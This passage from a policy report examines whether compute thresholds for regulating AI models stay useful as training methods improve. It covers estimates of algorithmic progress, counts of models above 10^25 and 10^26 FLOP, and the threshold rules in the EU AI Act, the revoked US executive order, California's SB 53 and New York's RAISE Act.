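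The other method fits trend lines to data on past models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that combines several tests of ability. For each level on the index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line through them. The slope shows how fast the required compute fell. The median slope corresponds to a fall by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the same slopes gives 60, the upper end of Barnett's range, but the author chose the weights by judgment. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

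The table compares the main estimates. Several appear in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay that represents only its author's views.

| Basis of the estimate | Times per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law fitted to models of 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Statistical model of benchmark scores, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 |
| Direct comparison of models in the same 2025 study | 10 | 2–400 |
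| Lines through models of 2023–2025, median | 16 | – |
| The same lines, weighted average | 60 | – |
| Experiments with older and newer model designs | 2.2 | – |
| The Epoch essay's best guess, all training included | 10 | 2–50 |

### Why they differ so much

One reason is poor data. Few developers publish their training compute, so most studies rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes its "confident" compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A line through three or four such points can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which produced the 2025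 estimates of 6 and 10 in the table, warns that a careless reading of its data would produce this number.

The studies also count different things. The figure of 3 leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The newer estimates include some of it. They may also include models that learned from a larger model's output, without counting the larger model's own compute.

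Statistical methods also rely on assumptions. The 2025 model behind the figure of 6 assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this assumption the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, or much faster. Estimates that agree may not be measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of 3 or 4 times a year. One comes from the training compute of past models, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices of open models.

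A deeper problem is that g may depend on how much compute is used in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design by training small models of both kinds. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a more than 20,000-fold gain. Most of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, much of the measured progress appeared because developers used the same few inventions in ever larger models, rather than because researchers kept producing new ones.

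If this is right, the formula T0/g^t overstates how fast abilities move below the threshold, because it assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally, whereas these methods help large ones more. The very small numbers in the table's last row might never be reached. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five powers of ten. The experiments also did not test better training data, which the Epoch essay suggests is behind much of the recent progress.

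The essay's author has doubts about his own best guess, which is that methods become ten times as efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, though better data and the effects of scale might explain it.

### Which estimates are current

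The estimate of 3 is the oldest. Its data stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing research from 2024. The estimates of 6, 10 and 16 include models released in 2025, so they reflect recent conditions better, but they are much less precise. No estimate in the table includes the leading models of late 2026.

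There are signs that progress has since sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This is not an estimate of g, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and OpenAI did not say how much of the change came from that. Still, a regulator should be wary of extending any rate measured before 2026.

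For a threshold, about 10 times a year seems a reasonable working figure, with 3 times a year as the cautious one. The choice between them matters a lot if the threshold is left unchanged for three years, but much less if a regulator reviews it every year.

### More models above the line

A fixed threshold also shrinks relative to the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the first model known to exceed it. The largest training run known to Epoch in September 2026 was still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same threshold is about 2 per cent of that.

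After three years of fivefold annual growth in the compute used to train the largest models, lawmakers would need to raise a threshold of 10^25 to about 1.25 × 10^27 to keep its place relative to those models. To keep it at the same level of ability, they would need to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 if g is 3, meaning that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a legislature has to decide whether it wants the threshold to track relative size or ability.

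Epoch counted at least 33 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Grok 4, which the list omits, is a third. Epoch found another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25. Even if the pace did not increase, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026.

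By mid-2025, most of the 33 were already well behind the largest in compute. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of them, and 19 of these used less than a tenth as much as Grok-3. Some were ordinary commercial or research models that attracted little attention, such as Aramco's Metabrain. But one of the 19, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among the strongest models of early 2025, so a model far behind in compute was not always far behind in ability.

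Much of the list is also guesswork. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For many of the others, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. When checked against models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put many models on the wrong side of the threshold.

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 showed the numbers rising quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the total were about 70 at the end of 2026 and developers kept adding two a month, it would pass 110 by the end of 2028, in the lower part of that range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the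 start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Its middle forecast for 2030 was 235.

The forecast for 10^26 looks too high so far. Epoch's data include three models above that threshold, though companies may have trained others without disclosing them. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, who said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes that the figure includes post-training. The forecasters had assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing at 4.6 times a year, but in 2025 and 2026 developers seem to have found ways to improve their models with less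 compute.

Over-inclusion is therefore a smaller problem at 10^26 than people expected in 2025. The same evidence makes under-inclusion look worse, because some of those Claude models were among the most capable in the world.

### What happens after pretraining

Scaling laws connect compute to loss, and lawmakers also rely on a connection between loss and ability. Algorithmic progress changes the first connection by reducing the compute needed to reach a given loss. The second changes with inference scaling, which improves a finished model's results by using more computation each time someone uses it.

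Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can use more computation to answer a question. It can reason for longer before it answers, or it can produce many answers from which a program selects the best or the most common. Their theory reproduces the earlier experimental finding that accuracy on a task rises by a roughly constant amount each time this computation is multiplied by the same factor. They trace the idea back to game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, was far stronger when it could search through possible moves than when it had to play its first choice, even though its training compute was the same in both cases.

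Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the main legal thresholds counts the compute spent on using a model. He suggests that heavy use of inference might make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute, though he gives this figure as an illustration, without a measurement. In one measurement collected in the Epoch essay, early reasoning models performed on science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute. Gains of this kind are probably smaller on tasks where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

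The connection between training compute and test scores has weakened enough to affect Epoch's counting method. Epoch was willing to infer the training compute of earlier models from their test scores, but not that of reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also reflect the computation they use when answering.

Developers can hide only so much from a regulator by relying on inference. Training happens once, but the extra computation is needed at every use, and someone who wanted a dangerous amount of it might need a very large group of chips. Barnett notes that such groups might already be monitored. He treats inference scaling as a more speculative threat to thresholds than ordinary algorithmic progress.

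Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, also weakens the connection between compute and ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took about 3 per cent of the compute. The usual way of counting compute includes only the small model's own training, although that model could not have become so good without the larger one. Because distillation spreads abilities that already exist, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP cannot use it to reach abilities that would normally take 10^26. New abilities should therefore still tend to appear first in large models.

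Developers also build new models from existing ones. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a base at least as capable as GPT-4o. If only the further training counts, a new model's compute can look very small for what the model can do. If the original training counts as well, many slightly different models have almost the same total. Epoch treats V3 and R1 as one model in its forecast, and warns that some of the variants this leaves out could be important. A law has to choose one of these ways of counting, and neither makes compute a good measure of how a model differs from its successor.

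### Is compute still a useful first filter?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker is the main critic of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she calls them shortsighted and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. More compute does not always mean more risk, and much depends on how people use a model after it is trained. If she is right, a threshold that worked when lawmakers adopted it will soon select the wrong models, and updating it will not help much because the relationship between compute and risk will keep changing.

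Heim and Koessler accept much of this and defend a compute threshold only as a first filter. Pistillo and co-authors take a similar view and, according to Ansari, want to combine the threshold with capability tests and monitoring after release. A filter has to catch nearly all the dangerous models without catching so many harmless ones that the examiners cannot keep up, but it does not have to rank models correctly.

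Recent models support Hooker's argument about ranking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. However, outsiders do not know which model used more compute. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the amount implied for GPT-5, a fifth of Grok 4's compute, is about 10^26. Both estimates are well above 10^25, so the uncertainty does not affect a filter set at that level.

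DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case for the defenders. It matched the leading American models of its time, but it is not among Epoch's 33 models above 10^25, so a regulator who examined only those models would probably have missed it. V3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 became the first model to cross that line. The model was prominent and DeepSeek published a good deal about its methods, but a less open developer might have attracted no attention at all.

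The 10^26 FLOP filter now fails. The threshold was above every known model when the US government chose it in 2023, and by now it should be catching the leaders. Instead it misses most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that Anthropic says pushed the frontier of what AI can do. The very strongest may still be above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads Anthropic's statement as leaving room for this, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A filter that caught only the top one or two models would still have some use, but it would not be what the defenders describe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, and the same evidence counts against that proposal.

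The defenders' case is stronger on the other half of the test. Thirty-three models in a little over two years is a manageable number for a regulator to look at, especially as many came from the same few companies. Kumar and Manning's upper forecast of 306 by the end of 2028 would be much harder to manage. But most of those models would be far behind the leading ones, and a quick check might be enough to dismiss them.

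A filter also provides warning, which is probably the best argument for keeping one. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator examines every model trained with more than 10^25. Under the drift formula, developers will be able to produce that ability with 10^25 FLOP after about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 60. During that time the regulator can study the ability and governments can prepare for it. The warning is longer when the largest models are far above the threshold, and there is none if someone finds a method that produces the ability with little compute from the start. DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with this argument, because larger American models had shown similar abilities first.

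Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would go wrong quickly, and the US figure did so within three years. But her broader claim, that compute is too poor a guide to risk to be worth using, goes further than the evidence supports. Most of the models known or thought to have used the most compute are still very capable, and a threshold of 10^25 catches nearly all the very capable models on which Epoch has data. However, a regulator who examines only models above the threshold cannot know how many dangerous ones are below it, so checking whether the threshold works requires testing smaller models too.

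*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies compare models by pretraining loss instead of compute and use it in shared safety standards. This would deal with much of the drift described above, since a better training method lowers the loss even when the compute stays the same. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general ability. Anthropic also expects a limit on loss to encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. And OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so companies would first have to agree on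 a common test text and keep it out of the training data.

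## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold apparently had not changed by early December 2026, although the European Commission can change it without a new law and governments and researchers had asked it to. The Act also lets the Commission override the threshold for individual models.

### What the number decides

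Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, gives the examples of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and an autonomous model that people can't control.

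A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of high impact capabilities. The provider of a model above the threshold must therefore show that the model is an exception, while the Commission will usually have to show that a model below it belongs in the class.

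Read literally, the Act requires a provider to report a model with high impact capabilities even if the model used less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* page supports this reading. But the Act does not set a test score above which capabilities count as "high impact", so a provider below the compute threshold can easily conclude that the duty does not apply. The Hague convention's clause on new derivatives had a similar weakness, since it left each government to judge when its own duty began.

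A provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source developers normally don't have to supply technical documentation if they publish a model's parameters under a free licence, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

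### Exceptions for single models

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the same notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require providers to base this argument on the model's capabilities.

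This should help the provider of a model that would have been impressive in 2023 but is now ordinary, because the Act defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. However, a provider may know before training starts that its model will cross the threshold, when nobody can test the model yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned model with existing ones.

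The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results and the number of users. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Commission must presume to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. The Commission could use this power for a very capable model that probably fell below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. Once six months have passed since designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

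Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, its AI Act pages apparently contained no such list and no decision designating a model below the threshold. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell which models the Commission classifies as having systemic risk, or whether any provider has successfully contested the presumption.

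### Changing the number for everyone

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. This wording creates a duty to amend the threshold but lets the Commission judge when an amendment is necessary. The Commission could also add further thresholds or measures of capability alongside the compute threshold.

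Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold applies to every provider.

| Provision | What it does | Who can start it | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | Releases one model above 10^25 FLOP | The provider | None |
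| Article 52(4) | Brings in one model below 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, or its scientific panel by an alert | None |
| Article 51(3) | Moves the threshold for all models | The Commission | None |

The Commission can change both the compute threshold and Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI. It has to review Annex III every year, but Article 51 sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold.

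### The 10^23 line

The July 2025 guidelines added a second, lower figure to help companies decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said such a model would be "indicatively considered general purpose AI".

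The figure of 10^23 FLOP roughly fits Recital 98 of the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general enough to count as general-purpose models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

Providers of models above 10^23 FLOP have to meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, while the duties on risk begin at 10^25. The lower threshold is only a rule of thumb. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute it used. But a smaller, more efficient version of a general-purpose model still counts as one, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Stack reported that Epoch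 AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The Commission wrote the 10^23 figure into its own guidelines, so it can revise that figure without asking Parliament or the Council. It cannot use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, which is in the Act itself.

### What Erben and colleagues proposed

The study by Erben and colleagues contains the fullest plan for keeping the 10^25 threshold up to date. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre released it in October 2025 as one of six outside studies, which the Commission says had also informed the guidelines. The study's recommendations do not represent the Commission's position.

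Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. Because of algorithmic progress, they advise against trying to tie it to a fixed level of ability.

Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues interpret this to mean that computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

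AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count that covered only the learning step would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute. The same issue arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce many answers before the training program can reward the good ones.

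Computation used to produce data that a developer could reuse to train a different model would mostly not count toward the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. It also gives developers a reason to shift work from the training run to preparing reusable data.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers estimate compute by both the hardware and the parameter method, then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose a company estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from its chip records and 0.8 × 10^25 from its parameter count. The geometric mean is about 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold. They would also let providers leave out minor operations that together make up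 less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. These margins are small compared with the tenfold steps in which lawmakers set thresholds, but a company near the threshold could use them to stay below it.

The study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP immediately and then having the authority that enforces the Act review it twice a year, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Since training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that has to last six months should allow for compute to double.

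The study's advice on timing is less settled than this summary suggests. A later chapter leans towards a permanent expert body that would follow the evidence continuously and could react to a sudden breakthrough. Such a body would need more staff, and developers would find changes to the threshold harder to predict. The study also considers an automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, but leading companies could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

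Developments since the study came out favour the automatic rule over regular doubling. If the Commission had adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2025 and doubled it every six months, it would have reached 4 × 10^26 a year later. That is close to the estimated compute of Grok 4, still the largest known training run, and far above that of most 2026 Claude models. The automatic rule would have set the threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10^25, which would have been more likely to cover those Claude models.

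Erben and colleagues assumed that growth in training compute would continue to outpace improvements in methods, though they acknowledged that this was uncertain. Competent reviewers would probably have noticed the change. But the plan treats lowering the threshold as a last resort, so a regulator who had raised it too far might have been slow to lower it.

### The review that began in 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Commission seemed ready to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that it planned to tell member states how it would do so at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2)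 already contains one, so they presumably wanted something easier to use. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

In February 2026 the review was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission put procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines, first and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower. This order suggests that officials cared more about being able to enforce the existing threshold than about improving it.

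*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold. Tens of models were expected to pass the old one within months. An act adopted by the end of January could have taken effect before enforcement began in August, even if Parliament or the Council had used the full six months to consider it. By April, an act could take effect in time only if neither asked for an extension.

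Parliament and the Council then amended the AI Act themselves. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems. Its opening paragraphs give late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the main reasons. The rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission's text of Article 52 as of 27 July marks no changes from the Omnibus, so the procedures for notifying and contesting did not change.

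The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, gain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it had already been holding with providers for a year when the powers began.

Safety incidents soon took up the Commission's attention. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about such incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Board met again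 on 18 November, fourteen months after the planned briefing. Uuk's summary of that meeting covers industry's adoption of AI, autonomous vehicle testing and the Board's own rules, but does not mention the compute threshold.

### Why the Commission has not changed it

A delegated act can bind everyone concerned within months, unlike a recommendation under Article 10 of the 1925 Geneva convention, so the formal procedure is not the main obstacle. The Commission has delayed before starting that procedure. Because it has not explained why, any account of its reasons is partly guesswork.

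Legal certainty does not explain why the Commission has not made the increase that France and Germany wanted, because a higher threshold would free companies from duties. The concern applies mainly to lowering the threshold. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, and Erben and colleagues say that the runs typically take two to six months. If the threshold fell during that time, a company could face duties it had not planned for. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds in advance.

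Lobbying does not explain the unchanged threshold well either, because the known pressure from governments was for a change. In the 1990s, American computer makers repeatedly lobbied successfully for higher export limits. In the EU, such pressure may even have made it harder to raise the threshold, since the Commission would have appeared to favour European companies at the expense of safety. Parliament could also have objected. In November 2026, two of its members joined researchers and campaign groups in an open letter calling for full enforcement of the rules on advanced models, though this is weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

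A shortage of staff is a reason to raise the threshold, because fewer models would then need attention, but it also leaves fewer people to prepare the change. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning staffing. The Commission has also had to build up its enforcement work and respond to the incidents of 2026, which probably seemed more urgent than revising the threshold.

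Checking companies' figures would take still more staff. The open letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues warn that comparing two estimates from the same company would not reveal fraud. Cloud companies could supply independent records, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

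Disagreement about whether the number should rise or fall is probably the biggest obstacle, and the Act does not settle it. The Act's comparison with the most advanced models suggests that the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. But the Act also requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues say policymakers have to decide whether the aim is to learn about new abilities when they first appear or to cover every model that has them.

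The evidence also changed while the Commission was deciding. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP looked reasonable in 2025, but the presumption would then not have applied to most of the Claude models of 2026, and the Commission would have had to rely on their capabilities or designate them one by one. Leaving the threshold alone has so far done less harm than raising it would have.

Keeping an outdated threshold also did little harm while the Commission could not impose fines. Since it gained that power in August 2026, the makers of ordinary models above 10^25 FLOP have had more to lose and more reason to contest the presumption. The Commission can reduce this problem by enforcing the rules only against the leading companies, which in practice would raise the threshold without a delegated act. But the other companies would still have the same legal duties, and they could not know how long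 the Commission would leave them alone.

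## US thresholds in the 2023 executive order and in state law

The first American compute threshold was revoked before it became outdated. President Biden set it on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen after much less training. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed.

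All three numbers were provisional and applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which the order required it to keep up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26 for models, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, apparently the first model above 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month, so the order provides no evidence of how well a general threshold of 10^26 lasts. State legislators later put the same number into statutes, which are harder to change.

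### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model qualifies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

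A university that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not take on the law's duties, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold.

California's SB 53 has two tiers of duties (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

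Revenue has some advantages as a second test, since accountants already measure it and it keeps its meaning when training methods improve. But it matters only for companies that exceed the compute threshold, so it can narrow the law's reach but not widen it. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if each of its models was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warned that more models could cross the threshold over time and bring in more developers. The Claude models of 2026 suggest that missing capable models is the more urgent problem. Most of them stayed within 10^26 FLOP by Anthropic's own count, which, like SB 53's, includes post-training. If that count is right, most are not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic had no duty under it to publish transparency reports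 on them. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because Epoch AI estimates that it used more than 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. A large frontier developer needs a risk plan, but the plan only has to cover its frontier models.

In SB 53, the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

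### How California's agencies lost the power to change the number

California legislators had twice considered letting officials revise the definitions. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update its definition of a covered model every year, starting by January 2027. A board would have had to approve the agency's regulations, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Dollar amounts in the definition would have risen with inflation. SB 53's $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it will slowly cover smaller companies as prices rise.

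After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group to advise on a new law. Its draft report of March 2025 called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted by the law firm BCLP in *From Veto to Victory*. In July 2025, SB 53 still let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, legislators had replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature. The committee lists this among changes to "address opposition concerns", along with raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

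The resulting clause is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider five things:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, including a duty to align with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes
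2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
4. how simple the definition is to apply
5. whether someone other than the developer can check the result

After its yearly assessment, the department can only recommend a change to the law, and the Legislature can ignore its report. BCLP's claim that the assessment ensures the law "stays current" is therefore too strong.

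Under the clause, the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This is clearer than the EU AI Act because it directs the department to follow the leading models instead of a fixed level of ability. The clause does not specify whether the leading models are those with the most compute or the most ability. The threshold could reasonably go up if the department goes by the largest known training runs, but it should probably come down far enough to include the strongest Claude models if the department goes by ability.

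The last three considerations are the usual arguments for a compute threshold, so they favour keeping compute as the measure. A lower threshold would fit the clause well, and the revenue test would make the change less burdensome than in the EU. Small developers who crossed the new threshold would have to give the state only a basic report and notice of serious incidents.

The California Department of Technology asked the public to comment on each of the three definitions through an online form and promised to review comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. By early December, it had apparently published neither the comments nor its recommendations. In August 2026, the State of California's entry in the register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed deadlines up to 2039 but no completed report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026),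 a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California still has to make.

### New York's original law and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The act contained two definitions of a frontier model. The main one required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training.

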